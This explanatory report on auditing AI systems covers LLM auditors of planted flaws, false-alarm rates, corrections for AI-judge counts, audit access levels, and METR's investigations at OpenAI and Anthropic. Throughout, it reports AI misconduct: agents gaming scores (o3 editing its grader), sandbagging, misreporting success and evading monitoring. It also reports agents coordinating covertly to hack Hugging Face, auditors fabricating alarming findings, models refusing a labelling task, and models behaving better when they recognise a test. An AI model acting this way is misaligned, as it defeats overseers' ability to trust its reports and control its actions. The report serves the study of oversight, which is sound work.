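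Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, says that unpublished findings by both OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the warnings, and that these findings are distinct from the published results. Many readers could have taken the warnings to be about the lattice papers. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, reported on 6 December that the two companies had issued a joint statement saying the unpublished research posed no immediate threat to the public, but also recommending faster migration.

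The NSA's urgency surprised the security expert Bruce Schneier. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), he notes that the post-quantum algorithms are all relatively new. That is a good reason to prefer hybrids while migrating, since with a hybrid, a flaw in one new algorithm would not be enough to expose the data.

Secrecy may be sensible if publishing an attack would help criminals use it before engineers can replace the vulnerable systems. But outsiders then have to rely on the companies and officials for both the discovery and the assessment of its danger. For the lattice results, by contrast, anyone can run the proofs through a kernel, read the formal statements and challenge CIRG's reasoning.

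## AI systems as auditors: tests with known answers

Most AI outputs have no checker as strict as Lean's kernel, and people can read only a small share of them, so companies and researchers increasingly use other AI models to check them. These auditors are opaque too, so researchers need to test how far to trust them. One way is to plant a known flaw in a model, then count how often the auditor finds it and how often it reports problems that aren't there.

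### Flaws planted in stroke models

Liu and Yang (2026) ran such a test in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, using models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. The data came from the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in 36 countries. They trained the models on patients who joined up to March 1995 and kept later patients for testing. Each model used 25 facts recorded when a patient joined, such as age, blood pressure and level of consciousness. Four kinds of model, from a logistic regression to a neural network, each predicted two outcomes: death within six months, and death or dependency at six months.

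This gave eight clean models. Liu and Yang made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models, 24 of them flawed. The flaws changed the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, which these models add up before converting the total to a risk. Subtracting 1 from the log-odds divides the odds by about 2.7, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. There were three kinds of flaw:

- **An under-predicted subgroup.** One copy subtracted 1 from the log-odds of women who had lost half their field of vision.
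- **A reversed risk factor.** One copy treated old age as protective, so an 85-year-old had a lower predicted risk of death than a 60-year-old with the same symptoms.
- **An implausible step.** One copy subtracted 1 from the log-odds of everyone over 78. A patient with a 40% risk of death just below the cut-off would have a risk of about 20% just above it.

The auditor was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It could invent patients, send them to a tool and see the model's predictions, but had no other access. Hospitals often have similarly limited access to commercial risk scores like the Epic Sepsis Model. GPT-6 Astra was told to explain what the model computed and list the model's problems. It was told the three kinds of problem, but not that anyone had planted one. It had to describe each problem in a form a program could check, for example by giving the age at which a step occurred and the size of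 the step. It audited each model three times in separate sessions.

Liu and Yang fixed the judging rules before the audits, and a program applied them. But they kept the plan in a private repository instead of a public registry, and they amended seven points before the first audit. One amendment fixed the tool's error message for failed queries, which had revealed the code that added the flaw. They also kept every query and found no attempts in these audits to look inside the tool.

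### Nearly every planted flaw found

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 80% to 99%, because the three audits of each model always agreed, which makes the effective sample size 24 flawed models rather than 72 audits. All three misses were on the same model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first in 68 of the 69 successful audits.

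Liu and Yang wrote a conventional program to detect the flaws, and it found all 24. They knew which kinds of flaw to look for and gave the program a list of established risk factors, while GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own knowledge of these. They had also improved the program's search after an early version found no planted subgroups in a trial run.

If an auditor knows what kind of flaw to expect, a program written to detect it may therefore be enough. An AI auditor would be more valuable for finding flaws nobody had thought of, but this experiment couldn't test that because the instructions named the three kinds of flaw. The flaws were also large, and Liu and Yang tested only one AI auditor on data from one trial.

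GPT-6 Astra also wrote a formula to imitate each model. On average, its formulas accounted for 97.6% of the variation in the models' log-odds, compared with 95.9% for simpler formulas that Liu and Yang fitted by a standard method. But GPT-6 Astra's formulas had a median of 128 terms, while the simpler ones had 42. A doctor could not understand a formula that long at a glance, though a computer can easily test it.

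### Most reported problems failed the check

GPT-6 Astra reported 1,132 problems, and the program could check 1,089 of them against the audited models. A step or subgroup passed if it changed the average log-odds by at least 0.25 in the reported direction. A report that a risk factor was reversed passed if the factor's average effect was in the wrong direction. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% of the reports to fail, but 60% did. After seeing this result, they sorted the failures by what the models actually did.

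| Result of the check | Reports | Share of checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 434 | 40% |
| Present on average, but below the 0.25 threshold | 412 | 38% |
| Present for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Most of the failed reports described something real but small. All but three of these 412 reports described steps in two kinds of model whose predictions change in steps. The median step was 0.15, which would move a risk of 50% to about 54%, and one in eight was smaller than 0.05. Liu and Yang point out that these steps are in the model but may not matter. They did not find the effects described in the other 15% of failed reports, which may be true only for one imaginary patient that GPT-6 Astra tried, or for no patient.

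The results on clean models are more worrying. GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of these models, and its lists averaged 17 problems, compared with 10 for flawed models. If a user rejected every model with a listed problem, the auditor's specificity would be only 12.5% (3 in 24). The clean models may have natural faults, but the first problem listed passed the check in only 6 of the 21 audits, and in 11 it was not found in the model.

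So the order of the list is a good guide when a model has a large flaw, but a user doesn't know in advance whether it has one. In this experiment, three in four models had one. If large flaws are rarer in practice, the first item on the list will be wrong more often.

Liu and Yang suggest having the AI propose problems and a program check each one on the model before a person reads it. This check requires only more queries to the model, with no data on patient outcomes.

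### Accurate descriptions of noise

The audits of clean models also listed relationships that doctors would not expect, such as two symptoms together raising the risk by more than the sum of their separate effects. Liu and Yang tested 601 of these on patients who joined the trial later. They counted a relationship as holding if it had the stated direction and its 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

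| Source of the relationships | Number proposed | Held in later patients |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 601 | 11% |
| Statistical scan of the training data | 101 | 28% |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 348 | 10% |
| Random pairs of inputs | 348 | 6% |

The scan's 28% is not directly comparable with GPT-6 Astra's 11%. The scan listed only its strongest candidates, once for each outcome. GPT-6 Astra's list combined three audits of each of eight models, and a longer list usually contains weaker candidates.

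A fairer comparison includes only the relationships that also held in the training data. Among these, 33% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30% of the scan's held in later patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra also found little that the scan had missed. When Liu and Yang counted repeated relationships once, 19 of GPT-6 Astra's held in both the training data and later patients, and the scan had found 16 of them.

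An auditor that describes a model accurately will also describe the noise the model has learned. Querying a model can show that it assigns a higher risk to patients with two particular symptoms, but checking whether those patients die more often requires patient data. GPT-6 Astra's own probabilities only weakly predicted which relationships would hold, with an AUROC of 0.66.

### Tests on language models

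Language models are harder to audit than a stroke model, which makes the same prediction every time it receives the same patient's data. A language model's behaviour depends on the conversation, and it may conceal what it is doing.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested Anthropic's own auditing methods on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide it. A person working with an AI auditor identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is encouraging, but two harmless models are too few to give a good estimate of the false alarm rate. A method that wrongly flagged 70% of harmless models would still clear both 9% of the time. The test also doesn't show what the AI auditor would have found alone.

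Training an auditor on planted flaws can teach it to raise false alarms. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded AI auditors for producing worrying findings, or for identifying a planted hidden behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. When every model in training has a hidden behaviour, reporting one never lowers an auditor's reward. Rosu and Wang had to include models with no planted behaviour to keep false alarms rare. These models made up half the training in their best version. They also cite an earlier benchmark, AuditBench, on which auditing systems in actual use largely failed against models trained to resist them.

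The documents given to an AI auditor can also affect what it finds. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) measured how much reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) AI auditors could draw out of other models. Giving the auditor example transcripts of the behaviour changed the result, and giving it the abstract of one paper on the subject had most of the same effect. Two audits of the same model could therefore disagree because their auditors were given different documents.

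### Reading the logs of AI agents

AI agents leave long logs of what they did, often including their written reasoning. METR had about 1,300 of these logs to read when it investigated the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of agents. It spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse them, according to *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026). METR warned that these models were often unreliable and might have made errors it had not caught.

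To measure how reliable AI auditors are, Hall and Thompson gave several AI models logs that METR (2025) had published with labels. The logs include 103 in which an agent engaged in reward hacking without being told to, and 1,014 that people had reviewed and judged harmless. In one case, OpenAI's o3 was asked to build a system to solve a programming problem, and it edited the function that scored its work so that every submission would pass. All the AI auditors recognised this as reward hacking.

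When Hall and Thompson allowed false alarms on 5% of the harmless logs, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability). In METR's 2025 test, the best auditors caught 80% to 90% of misbehaviour at the same false-alarm rate. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* puts GPT-5's catch rate for reward hacking at about 98%. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the logs, although Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked.

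These catch rates may be higher than auditors would achieve in ordinary use. METR found its examples of reward hacking by looking for unusual scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and using some AI classification. If an agent cheated subtly, kept its score plausible and used none of those words, its log is probably not among the 103, so missing it wouldn't lower an auditor's catch rate. To produce most of the sandbagging examples, METR told a model to sabotage its tasks, then had another model remove mentions of that instruction from the reasoning. METR says these examples are often obvious.

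False alarms are the larger practical problem. OpenTools reports about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. As with the licence plate alerts, this ratio depends on the base rate, and METR says the frequencies in its dataset are not a meaningful measure of how often agents misbehave. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) gives more realistic figures. In 8,600 real coding sessions, agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%.

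An auditor with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 95% would catch about 101 of METR's 103 reward hacks and raise about 51 false alarms on the 1,014 harmless logs, a precision of 66%. On 100,000 logs with a base rate of 2%, the same auditor would catch 1,960 real cases and raise 4,900 false alarms, a precision of 29%. Raising the specificity to 97% would cut the false alarms to 2,940, or three for every two real cases caught, which is about the ratio that OpenTools reported.

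Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that using them to catch nearly every case is not feasible.

### Correcting an AI reviewer's count

The number of flags an AI reviewer raises is a poor estimate of the number of real problems, because it includes false alarms and leaves out misses. If people check a small sample to measure how often the reviewer makes each kind of error, a simple formula can correct the count.

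The reviewer flags some real problems and some sound outputs, so

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for AI reviewers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating a reviewer's sensitivity and specificity from outputs labelled by people.

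Suppose an AI reviewer reads 10,000 outputs and flags 500, or 5%. Its sensitivity is 98% and its specificity is 97%. Then

true rate = (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02 / 0.95 = 2.1%

There are therefore about 211 real problems. The reviewer caught 206 of them and missed about 5. The other 294 of the 500 flags are false alarms, so counting every flag as a real problem would more than double the true number.

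The corrected figure is very sensitive to the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated real problems among 10,000 outputs |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0 |
| 96% | 106 |
| 97% | 211 |
| 98% | 313 |
| 99% | 412 |

Sensitivity matters less here. If it were 80% instead of 98%, the estimate would rise only from 211 to 260.

A small sample gives only a rough estimate of specificity. If people label 300 outputs as sound and the reviewer wrongly flags 9 of them, the estimated specificity is 97%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 94% to 98%. The true number of problems could then be between almost none and about 350. Narrowing the interval to half a percentage point on either side would take roughly 4,500 labelled outputs.

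With only 500 flags, checking a sample of them is more efficient. If people check 100 and find that 41 are real, then about 205 of the 500 are real, with a margin of error of less than 50. Dividing 205 by the sensitivity accounts for the real cases that were not flagged. This works well if the sensitivity is high, but someone still has to measure it separately.

### When the correction fails

The formula can produce impossible answers. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used it to correct the rates from an AI judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For the MovieLens film catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

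The formula can't make up for a reviewer that misses most problems either. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that recognised only about 20% of the kinds of failure in a company's AI agents. The judge flagged nothing in one set of conversations, which could mean that there were no failures or that it could not recognise those that occurred. Only people checking the conversations independently could tell which.

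Error rates measured on one set of outputs may also not apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether two reviewers of scientific papers had made similar comments. On a labelled sample, the judge had a sensitivity of 61 in 70 and a specificity of 91 in 94. The researchers applied these rates to 65,704 pairs of comments, including pairs in which both reviewers were human, although the labelled sample contained no such pairs. They call the assumption that the rates carry over plausible but untested.

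*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that assuming a judge has the same error rates for different models can produce badly wrong results. The denominator of the formula, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. When it is small, dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimates. On biology questions, the denominator for one judge was 0.38 when it graded one model's answers and 0.09 when it graded another's. In one comparison, using error rates from the wrong model led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. The models were small, but the arithmetic is the same for large ones.

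### Errors that the auditor shares

GPT-6 Astra was unlikely to share the faults of a logistic regression trained on stroke patients, but a language model may share the faults of another language model it audits, because both may have learned from similar text. All six models in the Last Secure Code Benchmark made the same password printable, so each might also overlook that flaw when reviewing another's code.

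A panel of AI judges helps less than its size suggests. If *n* judges make errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the panel is worth about

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent votes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. With independent errors, this would have happened on fewer than one.

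Choosing judges from different companies makes their errors less correlated, but not independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) built a panel of 21 judges from different models and prompts to label products for online shops. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same model family and 0.34 for judges from different families. The panel did better than any single judge, but was worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

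Models also tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. A model may rank its own answer first because that answer is the best, so the researchers compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

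All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 ranked its answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the panel also ranked it first, so its measured bias was only about one place. Revealing the names made the bias slightly smaller, which suggests the judges were responding to familiar style or reasoning rather than the name. Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked their own family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, though this average includes each judge's own answer.

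This shows that AI judges disagree in a self-serving direction, but it doesn't show which judge is right, because doctors have not finished their own blinded review. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier research that used tasks with verifiable answers to separate real quality from bias. This method requires an independent expectation, which people often lack when they turn to an AI judge.

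AI judges from every company share some biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their behaviour. AI judges' ratings tended to agree with the self-descriptions, but human ratings of the same behaviour did not. Adding more AI judges would only make the shared bias look like a consensus. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol would often "uncritically adopt the perspective of the agent" whose log it was reading.

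An auditor's leniency towards its own family can also distort a corrected count. Suppose two companies' models both misbehave in 2% of logs. The auditor's specificity is 97% for both, but its sensitivity is 98% for the other company's model and only 60% for its own company's model. It will flag 4.9% of the other model's logs and 4.1% of its own company's. Applying the formula with a sensitivity of 98% to both gives estimates of 2% and 1.2%, so the correction makes a modest relative gap much larger.

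To prevent this, people need to label a separate sample for each model under audit, without seeing the AI judge's verdicts. In the study of AI recommenders, the labelling form showed the judge's verdict, which could have biased the human labels towards it and made the judge look more accurate than it was.

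## How much access an outside auditor needs

People can label a sample of a model's outputs only if they can get one. For most commercial models, the company that owns the model decides what outside auditors can query and read, and often what they can publish. Researchers disagree about how much access an audit needs, and companies have reasons to grant as little as possible.

### The case for queries as a minimum

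Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should always have at least black-box access. They compare it with three other things a company could show an auditor: the training data, the training procedure, and the model's design without its trained weights. An auditor could discover a bad decision from any of these. For example, around 2017, Facebook's ranking procedure gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were especially likely to contain misinformation. An auditor who had read the procedure earlier might have questioned the weighting.

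The same data and procedure can produce many models that behave differently. An auditor who knows exactly how a company trained its hiring model still doesn't know whether that model rejects more women. The auditor can get direct evidence by sending the model pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

Queries also let an auditor test cases that have never come up. New York City requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, normally based on records of past applicants. If the employer never recorded applicants' race, the auditor can't use those records to check for racial bias, and the rules don't let the auditor guess an applicant's race. The auditor has to invent applications and run them through the tool, which requires black-box access. The same test still works if the company changes the model's internal design.

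### The case that queries are not enough

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Auditors therefore test the inputs they think of. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until an input contains a particular trigger, so even a million queries without the trigger will not reveal it.

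With white-box access, auditors can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a harmful output, and use them to guide their search instead of guessing. They can also train the model a little further (fine-tuning) to see whether a dangerous ability appears. This can help when a model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, because queries alone may not show whether it lacks the knowledge or has it and has learned to refuse.

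An auditor with only black-box access also can't see which part of a system produced a result. A harmful request may fail because the model refused it or because a separate filter blocked it. The difference matters if the company later sells the model without the filter.

Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the results of internal tests. The hospital risk score shows why information beyond the model matters. Obermeyer and colleagues found its racial bias without seeing inside the software, but they needed patients' health records, which queries could not have supplied.

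The two papers agree more than their conclusions suggest. Cen and Alur accept that auditors can't learn from queries what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and that some audits need more access. They would start with queries and add the access a particular question requires, whereas Casper and colleagues want white-box and outside-the-box access for any audit meant to be thorough.

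Researchers disagree about how far to trust the answers a system gives in a black-box audit. According to Cen and Alur, the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. A human recruiter can pretend to be fair during an audit, but Cen and Alur don't expect software to do this. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

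### Why companies resist

Companies worry about trade secrets, personal data and security. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure the most valuable secret, because a competitor could use it to build a similar model. Some laws address these concerns. For example, California's privacy law requires certain businesses to assess risks but lets them withhold trade secrets.

Even queries carry some risk. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites research in which outsiders used queries to work out hidden details of a model or extract its training data. A competitor can also train a cheaper model on the answers.

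These concerns are legitimate, but companies can also use them as a respectable reason to avoid scrutiny. Casper and colleagues note that Google, while lobbying the European Union in 2021, said there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

One proposed compromise is to let auditors run any analysis they like on the model without letting them copy its weights. The company could provide this access through a restricted connection or in a secure room on its premises. This would make the model much harder to steal. Auditors could still learn the company's secrets, so they would also need to sign confidentiality agreements, which can limit what the public learns.

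### An experiment with three kinds of audit

Individual audits give mixed evidence on whether query access is enough. GPT-6 Astra used only queries and found nearly all the large flaws planted in the stroke models. But Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a language model's weights and training data uncovered its hidden objective, while a team limited to queries did not.

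Goyal and colleagues therefore varied access, the number of queries and computing power. Their auditor was a probe, a small neural network that learned one audit task from examples with known answers. They varied computing power by changing the probe's size. At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's final output. The next level added one or more numbers showing how strongly the model favoured that output. Higher levels added the activations of the hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output. The team ran each combination of the three resources 64 times.

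The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

gap = |E[*f*(*x*) | group 1] − E[*f*(*x*) | group 2]|

If a model approves 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap in approval rates is 0.15. The team trained 1,650 small models on artificial data, with gaps of different sizes, and measured how far the probe's estimates were from the true gaps.

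In the second task, the probe had to detect a dishonest developer. Suppose an auditor submits a loan application that the model would refuse. The developer instead runs a very similar application that the model approves, and reports that result as the answer to the auditor's query. The probe received the auditor's query and the reported response, and had to classify whether the response came from that query. The team used another 1,500 small models for this task.

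The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A user asked whether a statement was true, and hidden instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. A wrong answer counted as a lie if the model was told to deceive and answered the same question correctly without that instruction. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instructions.

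The table shows how much each resource helped. The first row gives the reduction in the average error of the estimated gap, and the other rows give the increase in AUROC.

| Task | More access | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Falsified answers | About 0.19 in total, on average | Helped up to about 100 per model | Little, beyond the smallest probes |
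| Lies | 0.13 from the layer nearest the output, then 0.01 or less per layer | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with the most queries |

Access to the model's internals added little to the fairness estimates because the gap is defined by the model's outputs. The main difficulty is estimating two averages from a limited number of answers, so an auditor with that access still needs a large sample. If the auditor compares approval rates in two groups of equal size, and both rates are near 50%, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√*n* for *n* queries in total, or 0.10 for 100 queries and 0.01 for 10,000.

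With only the final output, the probe detected falsified answers no better than chance. Its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 regardless of its size or the number of queries, because an approval contains no information about the application that produced it. Access to the model's raw score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. That brought the average to only about 0.69, so even with the deepest access in the experiment, the probe often could not tell whether answers were falsified.

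This result undercuts a claim Cen made with Alur two years earlier, that black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful. But the probe judged each answer separately, and a human auditor could do more with queries alone. The auditor could send several closely related applications and look for inconsistent answers, as in metamorphic testing. The auditor could also pose as an ordinary customer, in what Cen and Alur call a "sock puppet" audit, and compare the answers customers get with those the developer reports.

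Full white-box access would make this task much easier, because an auditor with the weights could run the application through the model and check whether the answers match. In the experiment, the probe used only activations that the developer had supplied. A determined developer might falsify those too, though Goyal and colleagues expect that to be harder than changing a single output.

### When queries can replace access

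Goyal and colleagues call two resources fungible if an auditor can use less of one and more of the other and do the audit equally well. In lie detection, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, and 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer. As a rough comparison, access to one layer helped slightly more than a thirtyfold increase in transcripts. With both 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the AUROC was 0.98.

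An auditor negotiating with a company that refuses to reveal activations could ask for thousands more transcripts instead and lose only a little accuracy. This substitution did not work for detecting falsified answers, because extra queries did not improve a probe that saw only final outputs.

The AUROC also varied between language models. With only the text of the reply, it was 0.91 for Google's Gemma and 0.78 for Mistral's model. An access rule based on tests of Gemma would therefore give an auditor of Mistral's model too little access.

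More seriously, the lie detectors generalized poorly. With the most data and access, their average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they had learned from but 0.67 on other kinds, such as denying knowledge of a dangerous subject. On one kind, two of the probes did no better than chance. More transcripts often made performance on unfamiliar lies worse, perhaps because the probe was learning signs that a model had been instructed to deceive rather than signs of lying. An auditor looking for lies that a model wasn't instructed to tell can't assume that a detector will perform as well as it did in the laboratory.

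The results for the first two tasks come from tiny models with five inputs and three hidden layers, so they are weak evidence about a commercial language model. The explanations are more likely to apply to one: averages need large samples, and a yes or no alone doesn't identify the input that produced it. The third task used much larger models, but only on a benchmark of lies. The charts also show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which a real auditor couldn't choose without knowing the answers. But a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources.

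### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Goyal and colleagues, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) was the only outside investigation. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

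They agreed to examine seven questions. Three were basic, such as which models took part and what instructions they had. The other four were about the order of events, whether the agents worked together, what reasoning they gave, and whether they tried to conceal their actions. The agreement excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were adequate.

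The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. These findings reflect badly on OpenAI, even though it controlled the terms.

That control did affect the evidence at first. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. After METR pointed out the limitations of these data, OpenAI invited the investigators back twice and eventually supplied the transcripts of 1,196 agents that had used the board.

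The investigators then tested whether this larger set was complete. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that created each one. From this they concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This was a good check because a missing transcript would leave a message with no known author. But both records came from OpenAI, and the investigators couldn't search its systems themselves.

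The Decoder, a technology news site, reports what METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation. The table compares this with what the three researchers had.

| Access that METR recommends | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
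| Interviews with staff | Detailed conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None, because training was outside the agreed scope |

The main model accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI told METR that it had deactivated, encrypted and restricted this model after the incident, so even its own researchers couldn't query it. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had just taken part in an attack, but it meant the investigators could study only what the model had already done. They couldn't test whether it would do the same under slightly different instructions.

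The investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although copies of that model made up the other 5% of the agents. They found no case of it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. OpenAI supplied free computing credits for this work, and METR took no payment.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's private version had more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed only 30 to appear word for word. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, apart from omissions marked in the text.

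METR's investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and they say this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their main conclusions. OpenAI's own published account drew partly on METR's work, but METR didn't see the account in advance or check its claims.

OpenAI could set these terms because the investigation was voluntary. Goyal and colleagues say the breach didn't trigger California's reporting law, which covers a narrow class of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk.

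### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had more time for its next large investigation but could publish less of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Nobody can answer this by querying a released model, because the evidence is in the company's records and unreleased models.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on METR's assessment of Anthropic from August to October and held about fifteen interviews. The data METR received included measures of training, the computing power used, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one, according to METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

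METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI, but is substantially uncertain about this.

Part of the case rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. In Anthropic's version, scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

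Mowshowitz argues that someone who looked only at released models could conclude that ability had jumped once, with no lasting change in the rate of progress. Internal scores for unreleased models make that conclusion much harder to defend.

Access to private documents also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that a factor above 2 was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97.

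The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it hid how close the estimate was to 2 and how uncertain the company was. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

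Auditors don't always need deep access to find a weak argument. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that the report relied on a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and METR found fault with the survey's sample size and question wording.

For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help rival companies move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the risk METR was trying to assess.

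Because of the redactions, readers still have to trust METR's judgement on much of the evidence. They can examine the benchmark index, but it could support anything from a modest speed-up to a large one. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. METR did secure the right to say when its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A second auditor with the same access could test METR's interpretation without making the evidence public. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the full report.

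### Models that recognise a test

An audit based on outputs relies on the model behaving the same way in the audit as in ordinary use. This is not the case if the model can recognise a test and behaves better when it does.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *p* of ordinary cases. It recognises a test with probability *r*, whatever the request, and then behaves well. The auditor will see misbehaviour in only *p*(1 − *r*) of the tests. After *n* tests with no failures, the upper bound from the rule of three is therefore no longer 3/*n* but

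*p* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 0.1% if the model never recognises a test, 1% if it recognises 90% of them, and 10% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every test, the results give no upper bound. The auditor doesn't know what share of tests the model recognises, so running more tests of the same kind may make the auditor more confident without providing much evidence.

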